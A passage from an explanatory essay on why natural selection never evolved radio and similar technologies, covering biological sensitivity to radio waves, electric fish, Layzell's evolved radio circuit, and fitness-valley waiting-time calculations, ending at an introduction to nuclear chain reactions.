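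The fields in these experiments were weak for magnetic fields but strong for radio waves. In *Effects of low-level RF fields reveal complex pattern of magnetic input*, noise with a total strength of 17 nanoteslas, about a three-thousandth of the Earth's field, disoriented zebra finches. A radio wave that strong would carry about 0.07 watts per square metre. A transmitter radiating one watt equally in all directions would produce that intensity about a metre away, and a resting robin's whole body uses less than one watt. The compass shows that a biological molecule can react to radio waves, but the waves only disrupt a sense that serves another purpose, and only when the source is nearby or powerful.

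### A receiver smaller than a cell

Animals are short compared with most radio waves, which is a much greater problem for transmitting than for receiving. A team led by the physicist Alex Zettl made a radio receiver from a single carbon nanotube, a hollow thread of carbon atoms. The tube was about 500 nanometres long and 10 nanometres wide, similar in size to some viruses. In *Nanotube radio* (2007), the team reports receiving music and speech between 40 and 400 megahertz. A 100-megahertz wave is 6 million times longer than the tube.

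The device works partly by mechanical motion. One end of the tube is fixed to an electrode, and a battery charges the free tip. A passing radio wave pushes the tip back and forth. When the wave's frequency matches the tube's own frequency of vibration, the tip swings widely, so the tube serves as both antenna and tuner. Electrons jump from the tip to a second electrode nearby, and the current depends strongly on the tip's position. The process amplifies the signal with battery power and separates the music from the wave. The first song the team received was Eric Clapton's "Layla".

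Zettl says in Berkeley Lab's *Make Way for the Real Nanopod* (2007) that the whole radio would easily fit inside a living cell. Getting it to work there would be harder, because the inside of a cell is mostly water, which would stop the tube from vibrating freely. Berkeley Lab specifies a vacuum of less than 10⁻⁷ torr, about a ten-billionth of atmospheric pressure. The demonstration also used an ordinary transmitter, at most a few metres away, and an external amplifier to drive the loudspeaker.

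The same tube would be useless as a transmitter because its radiation resistance at 100 megahertz is only about 5 × 10⁻¹² ohms. Small size therefore does not rule out a receiver, but two organisms of that size could not communicate by radio.

### Bacteria that conduct electricity

Cable bacteria are the closest thing in nature to an electrical wire. They live in mud as chains of thousands of cells. The cells deep in the mud take electrons from sulphide, and those near the surface pass electrons to oxygen, so a current must flow between them. *A highly conductive fibre network enables centimetre-scale electron transport* reports currents of billionths of an ampere along filaments up to 10.1 millimetres long. The current runs through fibres in the cell envelope with a conductivity of up to 79 siemens per centimetre, which is about 2,000 times that of seawater but less than one seven-thousandth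 that of copper.

According to *Efficient long-range conduction in cable bacteria through nickel protein wires*, each fibre has a conducting protein core, which contains nickel bound to sulphur, inside an insulating protein shell. Some cable bacteria have poorer wires. *Long-distance electron transport in multicellular freshwater cable bacteria* measured a conductivity of only 0.1 siemens per centimetre in a freshwater group.

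These fibres show that life can grow a long electrical conductor, but they carry a steady current, which doesn't radiate. Even if a one-centimetre filament carried a current of one billionth of an ampere oscillating at 1.5 gigahertz, it would radiate only about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts. The energy it radiated in one second would be less than that of a single photon of green light.

#### Claims that organisms transmit

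In 2009 the virologist Luc Montagnier, who had recently shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of HIV, reported with colleagues that a coil of wire had picked up electromagnetic signals at around a kilohertz from highly diluted solutions of bacterial DNA. Allan Widom and other physicists later suggested that electrons moving around loops of DNA could produce such signals and that bacteria might use them to communicate.

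The claim is not generally accepted. Some of the solutions were so dilute that they probably contained no DNA, coils easily pick up interference from nearby electrical equipment, and no independent replication has convinced other scientists. The proposed mechanism also needs an explanation of how electrons could respond to energy steps billions of times smaller than the thermal energy around them. Even a real signal from dissolved DNA would not show that living bacteria send or receive such signals.

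Female silk moths attract males with a scent, which the chemist Adolf Butenandt and his colleagues identified in 1959. The scent alone is enough to make males search for a mate, and they detect it with their feathery antennae. This attraction does not require radio signals, although a participant in the physics forum also claims that scientists have known since the 1940s that moths communicate by microwaves.

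### Is half a radio useless?

In New Scientist's *Evolution: 24 myths and misconceptions*, the journalist Michael Le Page (2008) suggested why animals never evolved radio. It might help many of them to give silent alarm calls or find one another, he wrote, but a transmitter or receiver may be useless without the other. Natural radio waves, such as those from lightning, would give an animal no useful information, so selection would not favour a receiver. Without receivers, a transmitter would not help either.

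Light signals evolved many times, although they seem to face the same difficulty. A contributor to *Organisms evolving transceivers*, a discussion on another forum, explains that animals first evolved light receptors because they could use sunlight to sense their surroundings, so the receptors were useful before any animal signalled with light. Once eyes were common, an animal that glowed could signal to others.

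An animal could see much less by natural radio waves than by light. At 2.8 gigahertz, where observatories monitor the Sun daily, the ground and the animal's own body emit roughly 300 times as much radio energy as arrives from a quiet Sun. Radio waves also pass through or around many objects that block light. An animal that could see at 1 megahertz might make out a mountain, as one member of the physics forum points out, but nothing much smaller than the 300-metre wavelength.

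Electric fish are a closer test of Le Page's argument because they communicate with fields they produce themselves. Stoddard explains that the electric sense is ancient in vertebrates and detects the faint fields given off by other animals' muscles. Most bony fish lost it, but some later lineages evolved it again, and in a few of these, muscle cells became electric organs. Some featherbacks, relatives of the African electric fish, can sense fields but not produce them. According to *Mormyrid fish as models for investigating sensory‐motor integration*, weakly electric fish arose independently in Africa and South America, both around 100 million years ago.

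A transmitter can also be useful without a receiver, so the two halves of an electric signalling system don't have to appear together. Stargazers, a group of seabed fish, have no electric sense, but they give off electric pulses that deter sharks and rays. A weakly electric fish doesn't need a partner either, because it can find objects in the dark by sensing its own field. Other fish can then detect that field, which makes communication possible.

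Selection may have pushed electric signals towards higher frequencies. Many catfish hunt with receptors that respond only to slowly changing fields. Stoddard reports that biologists think this favoured electric fish with faster, more complex signals, which the catfish could not detect. But the fish's signals reached only about 2 kilohertz, and somewhat faster ones would not have been useful as radio. At 10 metres in air, the wave from a small antenna is stronger than its near field only above about 5 megahertz, more than 2,000 times the frequency of the fastest fish. Below that frequency, an animal signalling over 10 metres would gain very little from the wave.

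#### Hearing lightning

Le Page's claim that animals can learn nothing useful from lightning is probably too strong. *How Animals Communicate* notes that radio waves from lightning travel a long way and are often strong enough for electric fish to detect, and Stoddard writes that a thunderstorm within 100 kilometres fills the water with noise. This noise mostly interferes with the fish's own signals. But people have found a receiver useful without a transmitter. In 1895 the Russian physicist Alexander Popov built one to register approaching thunderstorms, and a bird crossing open sea might benefit from the same warning.

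Even so, a lightning detector would be a poor starting point for two-way radio. Lightning emits most strongly at around 5 to 10 kilohertz, where radio waves are 30 to 60 kilometres long and no animal could transmit efficiently. A receiver that evolved to detect storms would have to increase its frequency by a factor of about 100,000 to pick up signals that a small animal could send well, and there would be no useful natural signals at the frequencies in between.

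#### Radar in a single animal

An animal would not need a partner if it sent out radio waves and detected their echoes, as bats do with sound. The mathematics of sonar and radar is very similar, as Dawkins points out in *Good Design*, but sound is far easier for a nervous system to handle because it travels almost a million times more slowly. An echo from a moth 3 metres away returns after about 17 milliseconds by sound but after 20 billionths of a second by radio, far too quickly for nerves that take about a millisecond to fire. To detect something a centimetre across, a bat needs a wavelength of about a centimetre, which requires a frequency of roughly 34 kilohertz for sound and 30 gigahertz for radio.

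#### One antenna for both halves

One contributor to *Organisms evolving transceivers* objects that transmitters and receivers have nearly the same circuitry, so a single organ could do both jobs almost as soon as it appeared. An antenna works equally well in both directions, but the rest of the organ would have to be both fast enough to generate a radio wave and sensitive enough to detect a faint one. The first animals with the organ would also rarely meet others with the same mutation, except among close relatives. This is a weaker obstacle than the slowness of cells, because animals that live in families might overcome it.

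Energy is unlikely to be the main obstacle to the evolution of radio. Bluetooth devices reach about 10 metres with a few thousandths of a watt, and a small bird at rest uses about a hundred times that. Stoddard estimates that most weakly electric fish use 2 to 4 per cent of their energy on their signals, and that courting males of some species use as much as 25 per cent.

Radio was also less likely to evolve because the animals with electric organs live in water, which absorbs the frequencies that a small animal could transmit best, so radio doesn't carry far there. According to Stoddard, no land animal generates electric signals because air conducts electricity too poorly, so animals that live in air have no electric organs from which a transmitter could evolve.

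## A radio receiver that selection did produce, in a laboratory

Around 2001, random variation and selection produced a crude radio receiver in a laboratory in England. The engineer Paul Layzell was trying to breed a circuit with a steady electrical rhythm, but some of his circuits instead amplified signals from nearby computers. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, a 2002 paper by Bird and Layzell, describes how this happened. Layzell had supplied metal wires and fast amplifiers, which animals lack, and left only their arrangement to selection. The result therefore helps to separate two explanations for why radio is absent in nature, that living things have unsuitable materials and that selection has no foresight.

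### How to breed a circuit

Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a computer program that imitates natural selection. It stores each circuit as a string of ones and zeros and starts with random strings. It scores every circuit, then fills the next generation mostly with offspring of the better ones, made by swapping sections between strings and changing a few digits at random.

Layzell built a board on which the program could test each circuit in real hardware, whereas many engineers score such circuits in a simulation. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) describes a grid of wires with about 1,500 electronic switches, into which he could plug transistors. A transistor uses a small electrical signal to control a larger one, so it can amplify. The switches could connect the transistors in any way, which allowed about 10⁴²⁰ different circuits. The program could rewire the whole board in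 less than a thousandth of a second.

In early tests, Layzell tried to breed a NOT gate, a circuit that turns a high voltage into a low one and vice versa. He first gave each switch its own digit, but a random string of digits turns on about half the switches, which connects nearly every wire to every other and short-circuits the transistors. He then tried limiting the connections. For each of the grid's 48 rows, one digit controlled a switch to a matching column, and three groups of seven digits could each connect the row to another column. In each group, six digits identified the column and one turned the switch on or off. A circuit therefore needed 48 × 22 = 1,056 digits. With a population of 50 and an average of eight random changes per string, the first working NOT gate appeared after about 200 generations, or 10,000 tests.

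### Scoring an oscillator

The later experiment used ten transistors and a similar genetic algorithm. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second (25 kilohertz). Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, which stores charge and releases it through a resistor. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell wanted to do without one.

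A few randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, because they must first be at precise voltages and currents. When Layzell rewarded only oscillation, circuits that came closer to it scored no better than the others, so selection could not favor them. He solved this by also rewarding the strength of any output, even noise.

For each circuit, the equipment waited 5 milliseconds for the output to settle and then took 20 readings over 2 milliseconds. The score was

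*a* + *k* × (*f*min/*f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|)

Here *a* is the average strength of the output, *f* its average frequency, *f*min and *f*max the lowest and highest frequencies measured, and *k* a constant. A steady output at 25 kilohertz received full marks for frequency, and a steady one at 20 kilohertz received 80 per cent. If the output averaged 20 kilohertz but its lowest frequency was half its highest, it received 40 per cent. A circuit with an output at 60 hertz or below received marks only for strength, so it could not gain frequency marks from the 50-hertz hum of the British mains.

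Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency, with outputs of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell do not give the number of generations, but rewiring each circuit, letting it settle and measuring it took about 8 milliseconds. At that rate, 100,000 tests would take about 13 minutes, plus the computer's processing time.

### The circuits that picked up computers

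Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they were not oscillating stably. Their outputs were only 10 to 50 millivolts, and their frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were probably amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The signals were steady enough during the 2-millisecond measurement to earn a good score.

The board's printed metal tracks, which were there to carry signals between components, also served as the antenna. A short antenna supplies very little current, so the amplifier's input has to draw almost none. The circuits did this by connecting the tracks to a switch that was turned off, which had a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003), a later account in the journal *Leonardo*, credited the researchers with this arrangement because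 of an editing error. The journal published a correction attributing it to the circuits.

A simple test supported the explanation. In many of the non-oscillating circuits, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close, stayed high while the person remained there, and fell when the person made an electrical connection to earth. The test showed that the inputs could respond to very weak electrical influences, but it did not show that the signals came from computers. Bird and Layzell do not report switching the computers off to see whether the outputs disappeared.

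The circuits may not have received radio in the strict sense of a wave that has left its source. The equipment could measure outputs only up to about 50 kilohertz. At 25 kilohertz, the near field extends almost 2 kilometres, so a circuit in the same room as the computer would be deep inside it, like one electric fish beside another. The circuits could have received a true radio wave by extracting a slow rhythm from a much faster signal, but the published account gives no evidence of this.

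The circuits were incomplete as radios. They had an antenna and an amplifier, but nobody showed that they could tune to one station or recover a message. They used the computers' emissions as a ready-made oscillation, and the content of the signals did not affect the score.

### Circuits that depended on their surroundings

Other evolved circuits relied on accidental features of the laboratory. One of Layzell's NOT gates had no direct connection to the zero-volt line. It completed its circuit through the oscilloscope he was using to measure it, and it stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope.

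Some of the true oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. The computer could restart them, whether the iron was on or off, but only by setting the circuit's switches again in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspect that the circuits needed some electric charge left by that sequence. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type could change an oscillator's frequency by as much as 30 per cent.

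Adrian Thompson, another Sussex researcher, had earlier evolved a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz signal from a 10-kilohertz one. According to Layzell, the circuit worked over a temperature range of only about 10 °C and failed on another chip, or even elsewhere on the same chip. Layzell adds that fairly few further generations restored it. Jason Lohn of NASA's Ames Research Center describes a similar problem in Salon's *When machines breed* (2004). If circuits had evolved with a faulty power wire, repairing the wire often ruined the most promising ones.

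An engineer would reject most of these circuits as unreliable, but their faults show how selection produced a radio receiver. Selection favoured any effect that raised the score, including those an engineer would try to remove, such as interference from a computer.

### Gordon Pask's electrochemical ear

Bird and Layzell claimed that, as far as they knew, theirs was only the second device whose sensors had arisen in a way comparable to sensors in nature. They meant that a part built for one job had come to detect something new. Their example from nature is a tiny bone in the mammalian ear. It descends from a bone that supported the gills of early fish, later propped up the jaw, and eventually carried vibrations to the inner ear.

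The earlier device was an "ear" that the British cybernetician Gordon Pask grew in a dish. (Cybernetics is the study of control and feedback in animals and machines.) Bird and Di Paolo, in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* (2008), describe how he put small platinum electrodes into a solution of iron sulphate and passed a limited current between them. Threads of metallic iron grew where the current was strongest, without a furnace, much as metal builds up in electroplating. Threads that carried no current dissolved, but a thread in use tended to persist because current flowed more easily along it than through the solution.

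One night in 1956 or 1957, Pask and his friend Stafford Beer cut pieces out of some threads and watched them grow back. They wondered whether the dish could adapt to something less familiar, such as sound. They hung a microphone out of a window above Baker Street in London to pick up the dawn traffic, and increased the current when the threads responded to the noise. Beer recalled Pask looking at the dish and saying, "It's growing an ear." The extra current allowed more growth but did not specify its form.

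In later experiments, Pask trained a dish to distinguish a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz one, which took about half a day. He also reported growing detectors for magnetism and acidity. Cariani (1998) lists Pask's device and the production of new antibodies as examples of building entirely new sensors.

The evidence for the ear is weaker than the evidence for the evolved radio. Beer could not remember exactly how he and Pask had rewarded the dish, and Bird and Di Paolo know of no independent replication. The ear is also a better example of a new sensor than of an evolved one, because Pask's process was less like natural selection. The threads competed for current within a single dish, but no population of dishes passed on inherited differences.

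### When a simulation is enough

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not, in practice, have produced their radio. A programmer has to decide in advance which features of the surroundings to include and how they affect each component. Simulating everything would take far too much computing power, and a programmer trying to evolve an oscillator would have no reason to include radio emissions from a computer across the room. A programmer who did include them, and also modelled how an open switch let the tracks act as an antenna, would already have thought of the new sensor.

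The researchers simulated the successful oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuits, but the simulated versions did not oscillate. *Metasensor* (2024) reports that evolving a robot's sensors still often means choosing combinations from a library that a designer has prepared.

This argument applies only when engineers don't know beforehand which physical effect will be useful. If they know they want an antenna, they can simulate how different shapes send and receive radio waves. Lohn's group at NASA did this for Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission that launched three small satellites in March 2006.

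Lohn told Salon that his group gave the software as little knowledge of antennas as possible. The search took 10 hours on 35 computers. It produced a wire with five sharp bends and one gentle one, small enough to fit in a cubic inch. Salon compares it to a mangled paper clip. In the general method, as Salon describes it, the software joins parts of different designs, tests the offspring in a simulator and repeats this for about a thousand generations.

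The ST5 antenna is much more practical radio hardware than Layzell's circuits, but selection had less to produce. The wire already conducted electricity and engineers supplied the transmitter and receiver, so the search only had to find a good shape. Even a mediocre antenna sends and receives something, so selection could favour small improvements, with no threshold to cross before a design became useful.

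### Materials or search?

Both cases show that variation and selection can arrange radio hardware without foresight when suitable parts are available and partial success is rewarded. Nobody planned the antenna on Layzell's board, and the 10⁴²⁰ possible circuits were far too many to test. The search worked because circuits earned a few points for amplifying noise and more for amplifying a steady signal, and the program could build on whichever scored best.

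Animals lack both the electronic parts used in the experiment and a reward for amplifying radio signals. The 25-kilohertz target was more than ten times the frequency of the fastest electric fish, and many ordinary transistors can amplify signals at frequencies thousands of times higher than that target. The board also had metal conductors and a steady power supply. The nearby computers gave off signals that happened to meet the scoring criteria, whereas an animal that amplified random electrical noise would usually waste energy. Unsuitable materials and a lack of benefit are therefore more likely to explain the absence of radio in animals than a failure of selection to find the right arrangement.

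But Layzell made the search much easier than it would be in nature. He chose a score that rewarded early progress, and changed the score when the first one failed. The board let any component connect to any other, and he kept its supply voltage low enough that no circuit could burn out the switches. A useless circuit took up only about 8 milliseconds.

The circuits also did not have to communicate. The computers were already emitting signals by accident, so selection had to produce only a receiver. The experiment therefore did not test Le Page's suggestion that a transmitter and receiver are useless without each other.

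The more serious difficulty is that, in nature, the search for a design is not fully separate from the making of its materials. People had already invented the transistor and manufactured the ones on Layzell's board, whereas an organism would have to evolve its own fast amplifier. The experiment shows that selection can make a simple receiver out of transistors, but not whether it could turn a nerve or muscle cell into something as fast as a transistor.

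## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Wild organisms lack the advantages Layzell gave his circuits, but the reasons they never evolved fire, smelting, heat engines or radio are not the same for all four. The table rates six possible reasons for each technology. "Decisive" means the reason would probably have been enough by itself to stop the technology from evolving. "Contributing" means it made the technology less likely to evolve, and "absent" means it mattered little or not at all.

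| Reason | Keeping a fire | Smelted metal | Heat engines | Radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperatures no body survives | Absent | Contributing | Contributing | Absent |
| No payoff at small scale or early stages | Contributing | Decisive | Decisive | Decisive |
| Need for serial construction | Absent | Contributing | Contributing | Absent |
| Scarce or scattered raw material | Contributing | Contributing | Absent | Absent |
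| Adequate biological substitute | Contributing | Contributing | Decisive | Contributing |
| No copying between lineages | Contributing | Contributing | Absent | Absent |

These entries are judgements rather than measurements, because the causes of an evolutionary limit are hard to separate. Wagner gives an example in *Genotype networks shed light on evolutionary constraints*. In the 1980s, researchers screened thousands of mutant fruit flies but found only a few kinds of change in the number and arrangement of body segments. The flies' genes, the way their embryos develop, the diffusion of molecules through the embryo and past selection could all have contributed to this limit.

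### The entries most open to dispute

The need for great heat is not decisive in any of the four cases, though it is the most obvious reason evolution never produced them. Hearths and furnaces stand outside the body, copper can form from a solution at room temperature, and radio needs no heat. Heat matters most for engines, because an engine made of living tissue can't run hot enough to be very efficient.

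The payoff of an early version depends partly on what the organism already has, so the rows for payoff and substitutes overlap. The alternative to an early engine was horses for Newcomen's customers, but for an animal it is muscle. Both reasons count as decisive for heat engines because they apply at different sizes. Heat leaks too fast for an engine to work in a cell, and a large animal already has muscle. Trees are large and have no muscle, but they have little use for an engine because they stay in one place.

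Serial construction alone does not explain why smelting never evolved, because leafcutter ants also carry out a long series of steps to get food. They cut leaves, carry them home, chew them to pulp and grow a fungus on the pulp, which they eat. Their ancestors were already eating fungus grown on ordinary debris before any ant cut a fresh leaf. Selection can therefore build a long sequence if each added step is useful. In smelting, by contrast, a store of charcoal or a pile of ore is no use to an animal until it has completed the whole sequence.

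Salt water could serve as an antenna, but no part of a cell can move charge back and forth fast enough for radio. None of the six reasons describes this obstacle exactly. The table lists it as a payoff threshold, because selection would have to make electric signals thousands of times faster before the extra speed brought much benefit. It could also be a seventh reason, the lack of a suitable part to start from.

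Barriers to copying between lineages can't alone explain why no lineage has a device, since one lineage must have it before another could copy it. They matter more when different lineages have different pieces of the solution. Some kites apparently carry burning sticks, beavers haul wood, and malleefowl keep a mound at a steady temperature for months, but no animal can inherit all three habits. Copying would do little for radio, because no lineage has a fast enough part to copy. Bacteria do exchange genes across species, and Wagner notes that new metabolic abilities often arise this way, but bacteria have none of the four technologies.

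Keeping a fire is the only one of the four technologies with no decisive entry. Even one branch on a smouldering log brings some warmth, and a fire needs no precisely fitted parts. It is probably the technology that selection could most easily have produced as an inherited habit. Its absence may be due more to chance, and to the fact that the air and the land have supported fire for only about a tenth of the history of life.

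### How long a fitness valley takes to cross

Selection is slow even without a fitness valley to cross. In a population of *N* = 10 million, a mutation with an advantage of *s* = 4 per cent has a chance of about 2*s*, or 8 per cent, of spreading to the whole population. If it does, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s*, or 800 generations.

In *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009) modelled organisms that reproduce without sex and acquire, in a fixed order, mutations that help only in combination. In their model, a helpful mutant has a chance of about *s*, rather than 2*s*, of spreading, because the number of offspring varies more between individuals.

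Suppose each mutation occurs once in 100 million births (*μ* = 10⁻⁸), a typical rate for a change to one particular letter of DNA. In a population of 10 million, a new mutant appears about every 10 generations. If the mutation helps by itself, each new mutant has a 4 per cent chance of success, so the average wait for a successful one is 250 generations.

#### A harmless middle step

Suppose that the 4 per cent advantage requires two mutations and that the first alone has no effect. The descendants of the first mutant increase or die out by luck. Their chance of lasting *T* generations is about 1/*T*, and a line that lasts that long typically grows to about *T* individuals. It therefore provides about *T*² births in which the second mutation could occur.

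Each of those births has a chance *μ* of producing the second mutation, and each double mutant has a chance *s* of spreading. Success becomes likely when *T*²*μs* reaches about 1, which means that *T* must be about 1/√(*μs*), or 50,000 generations. Only about one line in 50,000 lasts that long. Since a new line starts every 10 generations, the wait is about 500,000 generations:

wait ≈ 1/(*Nμ*√(*μs*))

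The formula assumes that new mutants appear less than once a generation and that the population is much larger than 50,000. In a smaller population, the first mutation usually spreads to everyone by chance before the second occurs. In a larger one, the double mutant usually arises while the first mutation is still rare. Geneticists call this stochastic tunnelling because the population as a whole never passes through the intermediate stage.

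#### A harmful middle step

If the first mutation reduces the number of offspring by a fraction *δ*, its line will hardly ever grow beyond 1/*δ* individuals. At a cost of 0.1 per cent, that is 1,000 individuals, far short of the 50,000 that would make success likely. A few lines still succeed by luck, and the wait becomes

wait ≈ *δ*/(*Nμ*²*s*)

or 25 million generations, 50 times as long as with a harmless step. In this population, a cost well below 0.002 per cent would make almost no difference, because a line could still grow large enough before selection reduced it.

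#### A third step

Requiring a third mutation makes the wait much longer. If the intermediate mutations are harmless, a double mutant has only a 1 in 50,000 chance of eventual success, instead of 1 in 25. The line of single mutants therefore has to last about 2.2 million generations to make success likely. The table gives the average waits in generations for this population.

| Mutations required | Harmless middle steps | Middle steps that each cost 0.1 per cent |
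|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 25 million |
| 3 | 22 million | 2.5 trillion |

For an animal that breeds once a year, 2.5 trillion generations would take about 180 times the age of the universe. The third mutation makes the wait about 45 times longer if the middle steps are harmless, but 100,000 times longer if they are harmful. In general, each extra harmful step multiplies the wait by *δ*/*μ*. Weissman and colleagues found that their formulas for two and three mutations agreed well with computer simulations over most of the range they tested.

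#### What shortens or lengthens the wait

Very large populations cross valleys much faster. Ten billion microbes with the same mutation rate and advantage would acquire the two-mutation trait in about 6,300 generations if the middle step was harmless, or about 17 years at one generation a day. The wait is also shorter when there are alternative routes. If three mutations with harmful middle steps can occur in any order, it is a sixth as long as it would be if only one order worked.

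Harmless steps may be common in molecules. Wagner describes large networks of gene sequences that all give the same result, so a population can change one letter at a time without loss and come within one mutation of many new forms. His evidence comes from proteins, RNA, gene circuits and metabolism, and it is unclear how far it applies to a habit such as gathering ore. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* adds that random variation in traits among genetically identical organisms can speed up a crossing. *Game changing mutation* presents a model of sexual reproduction in which a single mutation may be enough.

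Sex can have a much larger effect in the opposite direction. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, found that a little mixing of genes shortens the wait, sometimes by several powers of ten, because it brings together mutations from different parents. But mixing also separates those mutations if the two genes lie far apart on a chromosome or on different chromosomes. If the middle step is harmful enough, the natural logarithm of the wait is then roughly *Nδ*²/*s*.

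In the example with two mutations and a 0.1 per cent loss of fitness, this comes to 250, so the number of generations needed has more than 100 digits. A large population is a disadvantage here, because the harmful mutations have to become common by luck before the pair can spread. A species divided into small groups may do better, since one group could cross the valley and then colonise the rest of the range.

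Other beneficial mutations can also hinder a population from crossing a fitness valley. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (2014) explains that a mutation that helps immediately may spread while the population is partway across. Fewer organisms of the original type then remain to produce the required mutations, and any that do must compete with fitter neighbours.

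Nobody knows how many mutations beavers would need to evolve the ability to build a blast furnace, or how each would affect their fitness. Weissman and colleagues say that biologists know too little about real fitness landscapes to tell how common such valleys are. The calculation shows that a population can cross a short gap when the intermediate steps are harmless, and that a long series of harmful steps is a far greater obstacle. An animal evolving toward smelting would probably face harmful steps, since hauling ore takes effort and brings no benefit until the animal also has a hot enough fire.

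### Do selection's general handicaps explain the absences?

Vogel lists six handicaps of natural selection. It has no foresight, it can almost never transfer an innovation between lineages, and it has great difficulty making anything but small changes. It also gets locked into established designs, even inferior ones, its devices inevitably have several functions, and it can use only local materials.

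Bone supports the body, but it also stores calcium and holds the marrow that makes blood cells, so an animal with steel bones would need other organs for those jobs. Lock-in makes existing substitutes a greater obstacle, because a new material has to compete from the start with one that selection has refined for half a billion years. A mine owner could keep using horses until the new engine worked, but few animals could keep a working skeleton while evolving a second one.

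However, Vogel's handicaps are too general to explain why a particular technology never evolved. All six also applied to the ancestors of birds and bats, which still evolved wings. Explaining why selection produced wings but not radio also requires knowing whether the intermediate stages helped organisms survive or reproduce.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his proposals for molecular machines, offered a more specific explanation in *Biological and Nanomechanical Systems* (1989). He argued that organisms can evolve partly because their tissues adjust to one another as they grow, and because many of their molecules reach the molecules they bind to by drifting. If a mutation lengthens a leg bone, the muscles, blood vessels and skin can usually grow to match without further mutations. A machine's parts have fixed sizes, so a longer piston may hit the end of its cylinder. An engineer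 can redesign the piston and cylinder together, but selection would normally have to change them one at a time.

This contrast between organisms and machines helps to explain why evolution never produced piston engines, whose parts must fit precisely, but not why it never produced hearths, which need no such fit. The need for a close fit does not always prevent a structure from evolving, since the bacterial flagellum has a motor with interlocking rings of protein.

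Yudkowsky makes the strongest claim about what selection can't do. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, he writes that humans can do things evolution probably couldn't do "over the expected lifetime of the universe". He quotes the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that a graduate student can do things in an hour that evolution couldn't do in a billion years. As an example of evolution's limits, he mentions that biologists know of only three origins of a freely rotating wheel.

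The wheel is weak support for this claim, because selection has produced it three times. Yudkowsky's formulas don't establish the claim, because they cover only mutations that help as soon as they appear or once an earlier helpful one has spread. They show only that selection is slow. The valley calculation is better support, because it gives a wait longer than the age of the universe for just three mutations. But it assumes one fixed route and a particular population. Nobody can rule out every other route to a furnace or a radio, so Yudkowsky is right to say "probably".

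One reader of the essay objected that blind trial and error can be worthwhile if each trial uses few enough resources. Yudkowsky replied that genetic algorithms do well on small problems but fail on larger ones, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially. Layzell's results are consistent with both views, since his trials used very few resources and his circuits had only ten transistors.

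### Vermeij's missing forms

Vermeij (2015), in *Forbidden phenotypes and the limits of evolution*, argues that selection can achieve more. He discusses 32 forms and ways of life that make functional sense but are missing from major groups of organisms or from whole habitats. For example, no bird or turtle bears live young, no mollusc is warm-blooded, no moss has a woody stem, and no organism builds rigid reefs in fresh water. He argues that none of these limits is absolute and that most reflect limited time and energy. Bats, for instance, don't eat leaves, because a gut large enough to digest them would be too heavy for strong flight.

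Vermeij's best evidence is the history of at least 35 kinds of feature that were missing about 450 million years ago but all appeared later, usually in several groups. At that time there were no flying animals, warm-blooded animals, spiders' silk, roots or leaves, and an observer might have concluded that such things could not evolve. Vermeij thinks selection overcame many limits as bodies gained more parts that could change independently, and as richer ecosystems supported animals that used more energy.

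The only limit he finds across all of life is the absence of wheeled transport, which he attributes mainly to the shortage of flat ground. His survey covers little that bears on the four technologies. It mostly leaves out limits set by structural materials and doesn't discuss smelting, heat engines or radio. It does include electric communication, which he thinks is rare because it uses a lot of energy.

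Energy explains these four absences less well than it explains why bats don't eat leaves. Making the iron for a skeleton or running a short-range radio would take a practical amount of energy, but running an early heat engine on food would not. Energy doesn't explain every entry in Vermeij's survey either. He calls the lack of live-bearing birds and turtles an enduring mystery and says the absence of venom in living birds is also unexplained.

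Vermeij points out that animals often use materials they don't make themselves, so they can get around some limits of their own chemistry. Caddisfly larvae normally build their cases from sand and plant fragments, but since the 1980s the French artist Hubert Duprat has given them gold flakes, and they have built cases of gold. An animal could therefore use metal without smelting it, but loose flakes have little advantage over sand.

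His historical argument applies best to fire, which became possible relatively recently and has no decisive obstacle in the table. It is less persuasive for radio, because an electric fish that discharges slightly faster is hardly any closer to broadcasting, whereas partly formed wings and roots could already be useful.

Any list of missing forms depends on what people think to look for. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* warns that people imagine possible organisms based on the world they know, for example by picturing animals with wheels. People also chose the four technologies, so the list may omit useful devices that neither people nor other organisms have produced. Biologists can study simple shapes more systematically. McGhee (2015), in *Limits in the evolution of biological form*, uses mathematical maps of possible forms, such as the shells of ammonites and their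 relatives, to identify limits on evolution, but nobody has such a map for furnaces or radios.

### A test case: the nuclear chain reaction

The six reasons naturally fit the four technologies that suggested them. Nuclear power, which Yudkowsky includes among human achievements, offers a separate test.

When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, it releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Physicists use *k* for the average number of these neutrons that cause another split. The chain dies out if *k* is below 1, continues steadily at 1, and grows above 1. Neutrons arise throughout the uranium but escape through its surface, much as a flame loses heat to the walls of a narrow tube, so a small lump loses too many to sustain the chain. The critical mass, at which *k* reaches 1, is about 52 kilograms for a bare sphere of pure uranium-235.

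Below the critical mass, a chain reaction produces almost no power. Each stray neutron leads to an average of 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons in total, or 100 when *k* is 0.99. A tonne of natural uranium gives off roughly 14,000 stray neutrons a second, so these chains would produce about 20 millionths of a watt. The uranium's ordinary radioactive decay produces about a tenth of a watt, thousands of times more. A slightly better arrangement, with *k* just above 1, could in principle produce kilowatts.

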